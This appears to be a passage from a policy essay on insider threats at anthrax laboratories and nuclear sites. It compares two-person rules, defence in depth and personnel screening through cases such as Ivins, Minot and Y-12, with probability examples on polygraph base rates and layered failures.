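The letters also make a case for procedure. Scientists at the institute could work alone in the containment laboratory at any hour, and an electronic system recorded when they came and went. Investigators used those records to work out how long Ivins had spent there on evenings and weekends:

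| Period in 2001 | Ivins's time in the laboratory outside working hours |
|---|---|
| January to July | 8 hours 48 minutes in all |
| August | 11 hours 15 minutes |
| September | 31 hours 28 minutes |
| October | 16 hours 13 minutes |
| November | 6 hours 20 minutes |
| December | 3 hours 4 minutes |

His September total is about 25 times his monthly average for the first seven months of the year. He was there on the three evenings before the first letters could have been posted, and on eight evenings in a row shortly before the second batch. According to the Department of Justice, he was "completely alone" each time. No experiment in his notebooks accounted for the hours. He said he went there to escape a difficult home life, but in his emails from those weeks he described things at home as improving.

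If the government is right, he needed above all to work alone. International treaties forbid turning anthrax into a dry powder, and the investigators thought that anyone who saw him doing it would have raised the alarm. A rule against working alone would have forced him to find an accomplice or give up. Even without such a rule, the spike was in the door records, where a supervisor could have seen it and asked what he was working on.

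A commercial laboratory in the Midwest offers a rough comparison. Ivins had sent it spores from the same flask earlier in 2001, and 42 people had entered the room that held them. Investigators ruled the laboratory out partly because nobody there was ever alone with the material. Researchers worked side by side in the daytime, and on the only four nights when anyone stayed late, two people were always present. This had little to do with security, as the company billed its clients for every minute in the laboratory. PBS's *Secret Reports* says Army auditors had found that contract laboratories did not screen the people who handled pathogens. This is only one laboratory, and it may have had no one who wanted to mail anthrax. But investigators could clear its staff with some confidence without knowing much about their mental states.

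The same auditors found that Fort Detrick did not give its pathogens the standard minimum protection that nuclear and chemical weapons received. The Army had a regulation on managing such substances, but two of the three laboratories did not know about it and the third ignored it as out of date.

A second person would have been less help if Ivins had chosen who it was. He was the flask's sole custodian and kept the stock records, which contained an arithmetical error and left out 14 withdrawals. His two technicians could not say what the flask looked like. For years they had grown spores at his request, believing that he needed them for experiments or to top up the stock. But he had added nothing to the flask since 1997, and investigators never learned where those spores went. Either technician might have watched him work all evening without realising that anything was wrong. This is why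 the Energy Department's older rule required both members of a team to understand the task. The FBI also relied on Ivins, who was one of the country's leading anthrax experts. He played a large part in the early investigation and supplied some of the samples it used.

Even if the FBI had the wrong man and the late hours were a coincidence, a scientist with a history that the panel considered disqualifying worked with anthrax for 27 years, and he could do so alone at night. Some form of screening was in place throughout that time and failed repeatedly, while a two-person rule had not been tried. Because an untried rule has had no chance to fail, the case seems to favor procedure over screening slightly more than it should.

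### Support, peer reporting and engaged managers

Some specialists instead conclude from cases like this that employers should spend less effort on testing people and more on making it easy to ask for help or speak up about a colleague. The National Research Council made this argument in *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2009), written after the FBI had named Ivins. Select agents are the dangerous pathogens and toxins that US law restricts to registered laboratories and approved people. The council wanted those laboratories to build a "culture of trust and responsibility", in which managers know their staff well enough to notice trouble and colleagues feel able to mention it.

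The council had several reasons to doubt that stricter tests would work. People in several well-known US spying and terrorism cases had passed their screening. Dangerous applicants are so rare that any test strict enough to catch them will also reject many harmless people, and a laboratory that turns away one of the few experts on a disease may not find another. Applicants who find the process intrusive or unfair may also start the job with a grievance, though the council found no clear evidence that this changes how they behave later. Finally, an employer may relax its other precautions once it has a test. A shop that starts testing applicants for honesty and switches off its cameras could end up with more theft.

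The government's check on people who work with select agents had rejected 192 of 31,349 applicants by then, or 0.6 per cent. Fifty-eight appealed, and 22 won. The council could not tell whether so few were rejected because the check was too lax or because employers had already weeded out unsuitable people. The check bars anyone who has been committed to a mental institution, but not people who sought treatment voluntarily, so Ivins would probably have passed it until the last months of his life.

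That exemption is deliberate and, on balance, sensible. If people lose their access for seeing a psychiatrist, those who most need one will stay away, and the employer will know less than before. But the exemption leaves the employer relying on someone else to notice a problem.

Lang, who directed the US Defense Department's Personnel and Security Research Center, goes further. He writes in a personal capacity, but bases his "commandments" on 35 years of research by the centre and others. He warns against trusting technology over people, citing a study of insiders who removed sensitive material, in which 73 per cent used no technical means. They most often hid papers in a bag or their clothes, and 11 memorised what they wanted. Software that detects large downloads would have missed them.

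He thinks colleagues are better placed to notice, but they have ordinary reasons to keep quiet. They do not want to be snitches or get someone fired, they fear retaliation, and they assume that somebody else has already reported the problem. He recommends that employers make it obvious whom to tell, explain what happens next, protect people who report, and present reporting as a way to help a struggling colleague. He also recommends that they follow up gently, because the signs are ambiguous. A man who slurs his words at work may be drunk, or diabetic with low blood sugar.

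Lang believes that even limited policies will succeed if enough people in an organisation care about protecting it, and that the most extensive policies will fail if too few do. He doesn't test this, and both claims are probably too strong. The commercial laboratory's billing system kept people from being alone with anthrax whether or not anyone cared about security. And caring may not be enough when the person causing concern is important. Schouten cites a survey by Bell and colleagues at a large energy organisation, where staff were less likely to step in when the other person's seniority made it awkward, or when they doubted that a report would stay confidential. The main obstacles were that staff were unsure whether they had read the behaviour correctly and did not know what to do about it. Training could help with those, but it might not make it less awkward to confront someone as eminent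 as Ivins.

The approach may also work less well in countries with an authoritarian past, where Schouten expects people to be reluctant to talk to a supervisor about a colleague in distress. Colleagues who do speak up can be wrong, as the complaints about Hatfill show.

The best evidence for this approach in the Ivins case comes from July 2008, near its end, when he told a therapy group that he planned to kill co-workers and others who had wronged him. Agents learned of the threat, searched his house again and found a bullet-proof vest and hundreds of rounds of ammunition. According to Lawfare, the behavioural panel concluded that only his involuntary commitment to hospital had prevented a mass shooting. The warning came from people whose job was to listen to him and who took him seriously, not from a background check.

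### The officer who asked about the president

Both approaches leave out at least one post, the president's. Major Harold Hering raised the question of the president's sanity in late 1973, while Richard Nixon was in office. Hering was training at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California to join a Minuteman missile crew. He had flown rescue helicopters in Vietnam and was expecting a promotion.

He had noticed a real gap. The two-person rule applied to him and his crewmate, and the Personnel Reliability Program let a commander take either of them off duty for drinking or erratic behaviour, but neither safeguard covered the president, and neither does today.

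The Air Force pulled Hering out of training. He did not get an answer that satisfied him and asked for other duties, but the Air Force moved to discharge him for "failure to demonstrate acceptable qualities of leadership". At his hearing, it argued that a launch officer does not need to know whether an order is lawful. Hering replied that he did need to know, because he was a human being. The board ruled against him, and he left the service in 1975 and became a truck driver.

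The gap is hard to close with either a two-person rule or screening. Requiring a second official to approve a launch would give that official the power to block a lawful order, perhaps with only minutes to decide. Screening a president would mean letting doctors or security officers overrule an election. The US Constitution lets the vice-president and a majority of the cabinet set aside a president who cannot do the job, but that process takes longer than a launch.

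For missile crews, the reliability that screeners look for includes turning the key when a valid order arrives. General Russell Dougherty later claimed that Hering had always attached conditions to doing so. Hering denied it and said he would have followed the order, though with a troubled conscience. An employer that screens for obedience may lose the people most likely to object when something is wrong, and a two-person rule depends on such people.

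## The case for combining controls, and how layers fail together

A two-person rule fails if both people collude, and vetting staff makes that less likely. Vetting misses people who become disloyal after the check, or whose families a gang has kidnapped, but a two-person rule can stop many of them. Hardly anyone therefore objects in principle to using both. People disagree about how much a second or third layer adds, which depends mostly on whether the layers fail separately or together.

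### From reactors to insiders

Defence in depth means arranging several layers of protection so that one failure does not lead to disaster. Nuclear engineers developed it to keep radioactive material inside reactors. They began with physical barriers, such as the metal tubes around the fuel and the containment building around the reactor. The IAEA's *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996) explains that the barriers themselves needed protection, so engineers added systems to catch a fault before it could damage a barrier. After the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986, they also planned more carefully for what to do once a reactor core was failing.

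The result was a scheme of five levels. The last column below gives a rough counterpart for insider threats.

| Level | Purpose in a reactor | Main means | Rough counterpart for insiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevent faults | Cautious design, good construction | Vetting, least privilege |
| 2 | Notice faults and correct them | Control systems, surveillance | Monitoring of staff, door records |
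| 3 | Control the accidents that designers planned for | Safety systems, set procedures | Two-person rules, coded locks |
| 4 | Limit severe accidents | Extra equipment, accident management | Guards who can stop a theft under way |
| 5 | Reduce the harm outside the plant | Emergency response | Police searches, evacuation, medical care |

The IAEA puts prevention first because measures that stop trouble from starting are usually more effective and more predictable than those that limit it later. It also says that the levels of defence should be independent, so that a failure at one does not weaken the next, and that having several levels does not justify running a plant while one is missing. Managers are often tempted to do so because the fifth level seems unnecessary when the other four are working.

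Layers are harder to make independent in security than in reactor safety. *The application of Defence in Depth in nuclear security* argues that the barriers around a nuclear site all serve to detect or delay an intruder, so they all depend on somebody responding, and if the guards do not come, extra fences only add time.

The best-known image of this idea is the psychologist James Reason's Swiss cheese model. Each layer is a slice of cheese, and its holes are weaknesses that come from mistakes, broken equipment or bad management decisions. The holes open, close and move. An accident happens when holes in every slice line up for a moment, which should be rare if there are many slices and the holes move independently. But Reason (1998), in *Achieving a safe culture*, points out that an organisation's culture can line them up. Culture reaches every department, so a bad one can open gaps in many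 layers and keep them open.

### When layers multiply

Suppose two layers each fail once in 100 attempts. If they fail independently, both will fail together once in 10,000 attempts, because the chances multiply:

chance that both fail = q × q = 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

If each layer fails one time in a hundred, and the layers fail independently, three layers will all fail together one time in a million. That calculation is wrong if the layers share a weakness. In a common-cause failure, one event or weakness defeats several layers at once, as when a flood disables both a reactor's main pumps and its backup pumps.

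Reliability engineers often estimate the effect with the beta-factor model. It assumes that a share of each layer's failures, β (beta), comes from causes that knock out every layer together, and that the rest are independent. For two layers that each fail with probability q:

chance that both fail = βq + ((1 − β)q)²

If β is 10 per cent and q is still 1 per cent, the chance that both layers fail is 0.001 + 0.000081, or about one in 925, more than ten times the figure for independent layers. Almost all of it comes from the first term, the common cause, which does not shrink when an employer adds another layer. A third layer would improve the odds only to about one in 1,000, compared with one in a million if all three were independent. The employer would gain more by making the layers less alike.

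Two checks on Nidal Hasan failed before the Fort Hood shooting because one relied on the other. The Army kept detailed files on each officer at his current base and destroyed them when he moved on. The appraisals that followed him from post to post were mostly yes-or-no answers, and Bunn and Sagan say that every one of Hasan's was positive, despite the warning signs. When an FBI-led counterterrorism team in Washington later had to decide whether his emails to a suspected terrorist mattered, it read the appraisals, interviewed nobody and concluded that he was doing research.

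The best argument for combining screening with procedural controls is that they tend to fail for different reasons. A second background check will probably miss what the first one missed, since both look at similar records. A lock's weaknesses have little to do with what an applicant omitted from an application. Engineers call this diversity. The IAEA's *Application of the Principle of Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (2024), a supplement about small reactors, still supports the five levels of defence but says experience since 1996 has shown a need for more independence and diversity among them. It warns that several small reactors on one site may fail together, particularly if they share a control room.

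### One hundred people with access

An invented site shows how much the layers might add. It gives 100 people access to something dangerous, and the base rate, the share of dangerous people in the group being checked, is one in 1,000. The chance that at least one of the 100 is dangerous is one minus the chance that all of them are harmless:

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ = 9.5%

One dangerous person is enough if people can work alone, but a two-person rule means it takes two. The chance that the group includes at least two is only 0.46 per cent. However, a lone insider may persuade a colleague to help. The chance of exactly one dangerous person is 9.1 per cent, so if that person finds a partner one time in ten, the chance of having two people willing to act rises by 0.91 percentage points, to about 1.4 per cent.

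For screening, the site can borrow an example from a 2003 National Research Council study of the polygraph, or lie detector. The example has 10,000 government employees, including ten spies. On a strict setting, the test fails 1,606 people, including eight of the spies, which leaves two spies among the 8,394 who pass. On a lenient setting, it wrongly fails only about 40 loyal people, but eight spies are among the roughly 9,960 who pass. The table assumes that all 100 posts go to people who passed.

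| Screening | At least one dangerous person | At least two | At least two, counting recruitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5% | 0.46% | 1.4% |
| Lenient | 7.7% | 0.30% | 1.0% |
| Strict | 2.4% | 0.03% | 0.26% |

The first column of figures applies to a site where people may work alone, and the last to a site with a two-person rule. On its own, the two-person rule cuts the risk about sevenfold, and strict screening cuts it about fourfold. Together they cut it about 37-fold, somewhat more than the roughly 28-fold reduction from multiplying the two effects, because screening also makes it less likely that an insider already has a dangerous colleague. Lenient screening adds little to a two-person rule. Strict screening adds much more, but to fill its 100 posts the site would have to test about 119 people and turn away 19, nearly all of them harmless.

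These are chances that the site contains the people needed for an attack. They are not chances of an attack, since a dangerous person may never act or may fail. They also rest on several assumptions:

- Each person has the same chance of being dangerous, independently of the others. The rate of one in 1,000 comes from the spy example. The rate for people willing to kill thousands is unknown and must be far lower.
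- Any two dangerous people find each other and cooperate. This overstates the risk, since they may never meet or may want different things.
- A lone insider recruits a partner one time in ten, whoever the colleagues are. This number is a guess.
- The two-person rule never lapses, and an honest second person always notices and stops the act.
- The polygraph works as well as the council's example supposes, and the dangerous people are already dangerous when they take it.
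- Nobody acts under duress. A kidnapper can turn an employee who would pass any test.

The assumption that people are already dangerous when they take the test is the one that most overstates the benefit of screening, because most known spies turned after they were hired. If half of the site's dangerous people turned after passing, strict screening would reduce the 9.5 per cent to 6.0 per cent rather than 2.4 per cent. With a two-person rule as well, the figure would be 0.76 per cent instead of 0.26 per cent. Repeating the test would recover some of the difference.

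Recruitment acts like the common cause in the beta-factor model, because an insider who persuades a colleague defeats both halves of the two-person rule. With strict screening in place, recruitment accounts for nearly 90 per cent of the remaining risk, and halving the recruitment rate would cut that risk from 0.26 to 0.14 per cent. Once a site has both layers, a good next step might be to make it easy for staff to report a colleague who asks them to bend a rule.

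### When extra guards make things worse

Adding people can also weaken a defence. In 2004, when American officials were calling for more guards at nuclear sites after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Scott Sagan's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* gave three reasons why this might backfire. A new guard may be an insider who can defeat the rest of the force. Guards may shirk because they expect somebody else to respond. An organisation that feels safer may take more risks.

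The invented site's numbers support the first reason. If it doubles its staff from 100 to 200, the chance of at least one dangerous person rises from 9.5 to 18 per cent, and of at least two from 0.46 to 1.7 per cent. Something similar to the second reason happened in the Hasan case, where the San Diego and Washington counterterrorism offices each thought the other was watching his emails, and neither was.

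The murder of Indira Gandhi fits Sagan's argument. After the attack on the Golden Temple, officials sent extra security staff to her residence because of death threats. The officer in charge of her security later said that the aim was to prevent an attack from outside. One of the two guards who shot her was a longstanding favourite, and the other had recently joined. Bunn and Sagan blame a "halo effect", in which people assume that someone they like is trustworthy. Down To Earth, an Indian magazine, reported research at Middlesex University in London which found that the best number of bodyguards may in some cases be as low as two or three. The researchers argued that a crowd of bodyguards might accidentally harm the person they protect.

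Matthew Bunn, Sagan's later co-author, accepted that these effects exist but doubted that they are strong. Sagan had illustrated shirking by assuming that a lone guard is 75 per cent effective and that each added guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness. The whole force then peaks at 84 per cent with two guards and becomes useless with six. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, instead assumed that each added guard reduces everyone's effectiveness by 15 per cent of its current level. The force then reaches about 92 per cent with five guards and declines only slowly after that. He pointed out that nobody had published data showing which curve is right, and suggested using mock attacks to find out.

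Bunn also thought that a larger force could handle a traitor better. One traitor among five guards facing three attackers could decide the fight, but one among 20 probably could not. A small force may also have too few people for a two-person rule. Russia's nuclear weapons guards use a three-person rule.

Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, built Sagan's three ideas into a computer simulation of a generic security system. The simulation supported two of them. Insiders among the guards could make the system backfire, and shirking wasted effort and made the insider problem worse. Because the simulation was built on Sagan's assumptions, it can show that the mechanism works but not how common it is.

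Bunn cited interviews with guards at some American nuclear plants suggesting that the rush to add security after 2001 had led to tired staff, lighter background checks and shorter training. A site that strengthens its guard force hastily may weaken its screening. The figures for the invented site support giving access to a few carefully chosen people, but the site still needs enough of them for two to be present whenever the work is dangerous.

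### Lapses that nobody sees

In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), the engineer Jens Rasmussen argued that breaking one defence has no immediate, visible effect when others are still in place. If a guard skips a search at a site with alarms, locks and vetted staff, nothing happens that day or probably that year. People are under pressure to save money and effort, so they drift towards the edge of what is safe without being able to see where it is. How far one of them can safely drift also depends on which other defences people in other departments have allowed to weaken.

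Rasmussen's main example was a ferry that capsized off the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987. The people responsible for the ship's design, the harbour, the passenger numbers and the crew's working patterns had each made sensible savings in their own area, and none of them could see the combined effect. He concluded that layered defences are likely to decay steadily wherever cost pressure dominates, and that if the mistake that set off an accident had been avoided, another would usually have set it off.

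This happened to nuclear weapons in August 2007, when an Air Force crew at Minot, North Dakota, flew six live warheads to Louisiana without knowing it. The base was sending old cruise missiles away for disposal, with dummy warheads fitted. At least five checks failed in a row:

1. The staff had replaced the electronic system for tracking missiles with an informal one, and the crew in the bunker worked from an outdated list. Six of the 12 missiles it prepared still had their nuclear warheads.
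2. A transport crew arrived early and towed the missiles away without inspecting them or checking that anyone else had.
3. The control centre approved the load without confirming that it had clearance.
4. The bomber stood overnight for 15 hours without the special guard that nuclear weapons require.
5. A navigator inspected only the six missiles under the right wing, which all had dummies. The pilot signed for all 12 without a final check.

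After landing, the aircraft stood unguarded for another nine hours. Then a member of the unloading team noticed something odd and a sceptical supervisor looked more closely. By then the warheads had been out of the bunker for 36 hours, and nobody had reported them missing.

Nobody in this chain meant any harm, and the warheads never left military hands. But a thief who knew about the lapses would have had 36 hours to act. If each check had independently failed one time in 20, all five would have failed together about once in three million loads. Minot was making only its sixth such shipment, so bad luck is a poor explanation. The Air Force's investigators found a general erosion of standards at both bases. A separate review led by retired general Larry Welch traced the problem to the Air Force's decision to merge nuclear units with others, which left fewer senior officers thinking about nuclear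 weapons every day. That loss of attention would have weakened all five checks at once.

Screening did not help either. The Personnel Reliability Program had certified the sixty-five airmen who lost their certificates afterwards. Its assessments of their loyalty and sobriety were probably correct, but it was not designed to detect carelessness spreading across a whole base.

### Three protesters at Y-12

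In 2012 an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters broke into the Y-12 weapons plant. They cut through four fences and set off several detectors, then spent some time hammering on the wall of a building and pouring blood on it before anyone came. The building held enough highly enriched uranium for thousands of weapons.

Y-12 had many layers of security, but its fences, detectors and cameras all depended on a guard going to look, and they offered little protection once the guards stopped doing so. Bunn and Sagan explain that a new detection system had been producing ten times as many false alarms as the old one, and the guards had apparently grown tired of checking them. The cameras that might have shown what had set off an alarm had been out of order for months. Armed guards inside the building heard the hammering and assumed it was construction work, though it was still dark.

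The protesters were outsiders, but anyone who worked there would have known about the false alarms and the broken cameras. The plant's mock attacks should have revealed such problems, but in 2004 government inspectors found that the security contractor had been cheating in these exercises for years. Managers had told the guards which buildings would be targets, swapped in the best-prepared guards and kept others armed on standby. Several participants said that the defenders had disabled the sensors on their laser-tag gear so the system could not record them as shot. The contractor received top marks and $2.2 million in bonuses.

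A layer that raises too many false alarms can make the people who respond to it less careful, and strict screening carries this risk too. In the council's example, the strict polygraph setting wrongly fails about 200 loyal employees for every spy it catches, and somebody has to investigate them all. An investigator who has cleared 150 people in a row may well treat the next case as a formality, as the guards did with their alarms. The figures for the invented site leave out this effect because they assume that the employer rejects everyone who fails.

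### The insider who studies the layers

The Swiss cheese model describes accidents, in which the holes in several layers of defence line up by chance, but an insider can wait for them to line up. If a site has three layers, each out of action on one day in ten independently of the others, a thief who picks a day at random has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting past all three. An insider who can see the state of each layer needs only one day when all three are down. The chance of at least one such day is 22 per cent over a year of 250 working days and 63 per cent over four years. Independent layers therefore give less protection against an insider who can choose when to act.

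Robert Hanssen searched the FBI's database for his own name, changed how he contacted the Russians whenever he felt close to discovery, and avoided any move within the bureau that would have required a polygraph test. He pleaded guilty in 2001 to 15 counts of espionage. A US Department of Justice review listed several motives, including a firm belief that he could get away with it.

Bunn and Sagan found the same pattern in a study of insiders who sabotaged computer systems. Most had used their knowledge of the security to create routes into the system unknown to the organisation. Layers offer no protection on a path their designers never considered. Bunn and Sagan recommend hiring people with a hacker's mindset to look for such paths, and most closely reviewing and monitoring the people who know most about the defences.

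Reactor designers face a similar problem with the steel vessel around the core. If the vessel burst suddenly, no independent layer could make up for it, so they choose the steel with special care, inspect it often and build it stronger than it should need to be. Some jobs pose the same problem, because the head of security or the administrator of the access system may be able to switch off most of the other layers, and an employer can't put an independent layer behind every such person. Strict screening makes more sense for these few posts than for the whole workforce. It would be better still to divide the post, so that whoever changes the access list cannot also edit the log of changes.

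### Complacency

Each layer can become a reason to neglect the others. The National Research Council warned about employers who relax their other precautions once they have a test, and the invented site illustrates the effect. With a two-person rule and no screening, its figure is 1.4 per cent. If it then introduces the strict polygraph, gains confidence in its staff and lets them work alone, the figure rises to 2.4 per cent. The site has turned away 19 applicants, most of them harmless, and is less safe than before. With the lenient test, the figure would be 7.7 per cent.

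Overconfidence in staff is most likely in organisations that think of them as an elite. Bunn and Sagan observe that intelligence agencies and many nuclear organisations praise their employees' loyalty to keep up morale, and that managers can come to believe that insider threats are a problem only elsewhere. Robert Hanssen spied for Moscow while working for the FBI, which was responsible for catching spies. Procedures can also make managers overconfident, for example if a manager who trusts the locks stops asking why an employee has become so angry.

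Complacency also affects preparations for failure. Japan's nuclear industry promoted what Funabashi and Kitazawa (quoted by Bunn and Sagan) call a "myth of absolute safety". In 2010, a prefecture whose nuclear plant had shut down after a 2007 earthquake wanted to rehearse a nuclear accident caused by an earthquake. The regulator advised that this would cause unnecessary anxiety, so the prefecture rehearsed one caused by heavy snow instead. The following March, an earthquake and tsunami struck the Fukushima Daiichi plant, whose emergency plan reportedly called a severe accident "practically unthinkable".

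### Keeping the layers apart

These failures suggest that an employer should choose layers that fail for different reasons, which favours one good check of the person plus one good limit on the act over two of either. Different people should run the layers, using different information. If one layer is out of action, the dangerous work should stop, as the IAEA says of reactors. At Y-12, this would have meant moving guards or halting operations when the cameras broke, instead of leaving the repair until somebody had time.

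Each layer also needs its own tests, because a year without an incident shows only that the layers did not all fail at once while someone was trying to get through. A manager can plant a test sample to see whether the exit detector sounds, or ask an employee to request an improper exception and count how many colleagues report it. The tests must be unannounced, and bonuses should not depend on the results in a way that rewards cheating.

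Adding rules can also do harm. Bunn and Sagan quote a security specialist's estimate that at least 30 per cent of the security rules in any large organisation are pointless, ineffective or harmful. The figure is a guess from experience, but it is plausible that people who ignore a silly rule get used to ignoring rules. Rasmussen thought campaigns for a better safety culture work only as long as someone keeps up the pressure. He preferred to make the limits of safe work visible, so that people know when they are close to them.

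Limiting the damage is the layer least likely to share a weakness with the others, because it does not depend on anyone having judged a colleague correctly or followed a rule that day. For sabotage at a reactor, this mostly means the same precautions used for accidents, such as spare power and a way to keep the fuel under water. The damage from theft is harder to limit, because stolen uranium could be anywhere once it leaves the site. But the US government has pressed other countries to ship plutonium and highly enriched uranium in forms that a thief who got past every other layer would still have to process chemically before making a bomb.

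## Can a dangerous person be identified in advance?

Unlike a lock, screening has to pick out a few dangerous people from among many colleagues who look much like them. How well a check can do this depends partly on its accuracy but mostly on how rare dangerous people are.

### Ten spies among ten thousand

A polygraph records responses such as pulse, breathing and sweating while an examiner asks questions. The US Department of Energy began testing some staff at its nuclear weapons laboratories after allegations that Wen Ho Lee, a scientist at Los Alamos, had spied for China. No court convicted him of spying. The department then asked for a scientific review of the test.

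The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) is the source of the earlier example of 10,000 employees and ten spies. On the strict setting, the polygraph catches eight spies but also fails 1,598 loyal employees, who are false positives, meaning harmless people whom a check marks as dangerous. On the lenient setting, it fails only 39 loyal employees but misses eight of the spies.

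The lenient setting classifies more than 99.5 per cent of employees correctly, but passing everyone without testing them would classify 99.9 per cent correctly.

Both settings assume an accuracy index of 0.90. The index is the chance that a random spy would look more deceptive on the test than a random loyal employee, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The council doubted that real screening could reach 0.90. In its simple statistical model, an index of 0.80 would mean failing roughly 3,600 loyal employees to catch the same eight spies.

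The test is much more useful when guilty people are common. The table below shows the results for different groups of 10,000 people at the strict setting, which catches 80 per cent of the guilty and wrongly fails 16 per cent of the innocent.

| Share who are guilty | Guilty people who fail | Innocent people who fail | Innocent failures per guilty one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 4,000 | 800 | 0.2 |
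| 1 in 10 | 800 | 1,440 | 1.8 |
| 1 in 100 | 80 | 1,584 | 20 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8 | 1,598 | 200 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.08 | 1,600 | 20,000 |

The top row applies to a detective whose suspects are as likely as not to be guilty, while an employer looking for spies is probably nearer the bottom row. About 200 Americans have been convicted of spying since the Second World War, and more than 20 million have held security clearances, which is about one conviction for every 100,000 clearance holders. Some spies were never caught, but even if there were ten times as many spies as convictions, the rate would be only one in 10,000. Nobody knows the rate for people willing to release a pathogen or wreck a reactor.

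Improving the test helps less than one might expect. If one employee in 1,000 is a spy, the strict setting could wrongly fail only eight loyal employees, instead of 1,598, for spies to make up half of those who fail. Doctors also screen for diseases with imperfect tests, but they can often follow a worrying result with a more accurate one. The council pointed out that the polygraph has no such follow-up, so investigators would have to clear the 1,598 loyal employees some other way.

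The evidence for the polygraph's accuracy is also thin. The council relied on 57 studies, all about specific incidents and most using mock crimes. When investigating a specific incident, an examiner can ask a precise question, such as whether somebody took the file home yesterday. Screening employees requires vaguer questions, such as whether they have ever revealed secrets to an unauthorised person, and honest people may be unsure of the answer. There is also some evidence that truthful people may react like liars if they belong to a stigmatised group or know that others think them guilty.

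When the National Academies announced the study in October 2002, they noted that the example also assumes no spy has learned to beat the test. The CIA officer Aldrich Ames passed lie detector tests during the nine years he sold secrets to Moscow.

Advocates of the polygraph can still argue that it is useful because people believe in it. A spy who expects to fail may not apply, and a nervous employee may confess to something. The council thought both effects were probably real. Robert Hanssen's efforts to avoid a test may have limited his access, though he kept spying. An employer that wants only these effects can set the test leniently and accuse almost nobody, but it is then unlikely to catch many spies.

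According to *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (Cumming, 2007), on 30 October 2006 the department stopped using polygraph tests to screen applicants and employees without a specific cause. Testing only people investigators already have some reason to suspect should increase the proportion of real threats among those tested.

### Questionnaires about honesty

Many private employers use integrity tests, which are questionnaires about honesty and reliability. Some include direct questions about what an applicant thinks of theft and whether they have ever stolen from an employer. Others measure traits such as dependability and hostility to authority. Unlike the polygraph, these tests have a large research literature.

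The studies mostly report correlations, which run from 0 for no relationship to 1 for a perfect one. *Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of Integrity Test Validities* (Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt, 1993) pooled 665 correlations covering 576,460 data points. Integrity test scores predicted supervisors' ratings of job performance with a correlation of 0.41, which is high for a questionnaire. They also predicted theft, disciplinary trouble and absence. The technical report version, *Meta-Analysis of Integrity Test Validities*, adds that the tests predicted disruptive behaviour in general better than they predicted theft alone.

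*The Criterion-Related Validity of Integrity Tests* (Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues, 2012) pooled 104 studies that met professional standards for validating such tests. The correlation between test scores and misconduct was 0.42 when workers reported their own misconduct, but only 0.15 when researchers used employers' records and 0.11 when they asked other people. Someone who admits on the test to stealing will probably admit it again in a survey, so the higher figure may partly reflect willingness to confess.

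In practical terms, suppose an employer divides its staff into a better half and a worse half, once by test score and once by behaviour. With a correlation of 0.42, about 64 per cent of the people in the worse half on the test would also be in the worse half for behaviour. With 0.15 it would be about 55 per cent, and with no relationship at all it would be 50. (These figures assume that both measures follow a bell curve.)

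Studies by the companies that sell the tests found a correlation of 0.27 between test scores and job performance, while studies by other researchers found 0.12.

The older team, Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt, objected to the new results in *Integrity Tests Predict Counterproductive Work Behaviors and Job Performance Well* (2012), saying that their critics had analysed only part of the available data. Van Iddekinge and his co-authors replied in *The Critical Role of the Research Question, Inclusion Criteria, and Transparency* (2012) that only about 30 per cent of the 1993 studies they could obtain met their standards. Sackett and Schmitt then tried to make sense of the disagreement in *On Reconciling Conflicting Meta-Analytic Findings Regarding Integrity Test Validity* (2012), published in the same journal.

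This dispute hardly matters for catastrophic insiders, because the studies measure outcomes such as lateness and petty theft, which are common enough to count, rather than sabotage or mass murder. The National Research Council's 2009 report on pathogen laboratories found no research linking integrity test scores to the kinds of betrayal that matter in national security. There may be some link, since people who break one rule often break others, but the council doubted that someone who would help steal laboratory equipment would also knowingly help steal a pathogen for terrorists. A person who wants to betray an employer for a cause may well be punctual, sober and scrupulous about expenses.

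### Personality tests

Clinical personality tests screen for mental disorder rather than dishonesty. The best known is the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), which dates from the 1930s. Employers use it to assess nuclear plant workers, police officers, pilots and air traffic controllers. About half of US states require police candidates to take some kind of clinical test.

These tests may well identify people who should not carry a gun or run a control room. It is less clear whether they can identify a terrorist. The council quoted a 2004 review, written for a US intelligence agency, that found mental illness was as rare among imprisoned terrorists as in the general population, or rarer. It found little evidence that bioterrorists would be more likely to have a particular disorder than to be motivated by a cause or by money.

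However, most of that research concerns members of groups, which have reasons to reject unstable recruits. Bruce Ivins, if he sent the anthrax letters, acted alone and had a long history of mental illness. Personality tests might work better on insiders like him, but there are too few of them to find out.

Even a perfect test for mental illness would be a poor way to identify dangerous people. About a quarter of adults have clinical anxiety or depression at some time in their lives. Even among people with serious mental illness, fewer than 3 per cent commit violent acts, which is only slightly above the rate for the general population. An employer that excluded everyone with a mental illness would lose a large part of its workforce and still employ most of the people who might do harm.

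### What 192 refusals prove

The US government's check on people who want to work with select agents is simpler. The FBI searches its databases for a fixed list of disqualifying facts, such as a serious criminal charge, a dishonourable discharge from the armed forces or involvement with a terrorist group, so nobody has to judge the applicant's character.

An appeal against a refusal could only correct factual errors. Applicants had won 22 appeals by 2009, so at least 11 per cent of the 192 refusals were based on factual errors. Some people who did not appeal may also have been refused by mistake.

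The number of refusals is almost no evidence about safety, because nobody knows how many dangerous people applied. If they were as rare as convicted spies, the expected number among the 31,349 applications up to then would be about 0.3. A useless check would probably have had the same record as a perfect one, with no attacks by anyone who had passed.

The fixed list makes the check consistent but inflexible. A conviction counts no matter how old it is, and in 2009 nobody could take the circumstances into account. The council recommended letting people explain those circumstances on appeal. It decided against adding a check on applicants' finances, partly because it could not find a sensible cut-off. Many students have heavy debts, and scientists from abroad may have no credit history.

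Motives also change over time. Money was the only motive for 74 per cent of the American spies who started in the 1980s, but for only 7 per cent, or one person, of those who started from 1990 onwards. Divided loyalties became much more common. Money was still one of several motives in many of the later cases, so credit checks would still have had some use, but an agency that based its screening on the 1980s cases would have given debt too much weight.

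### People who change, and the signs they give

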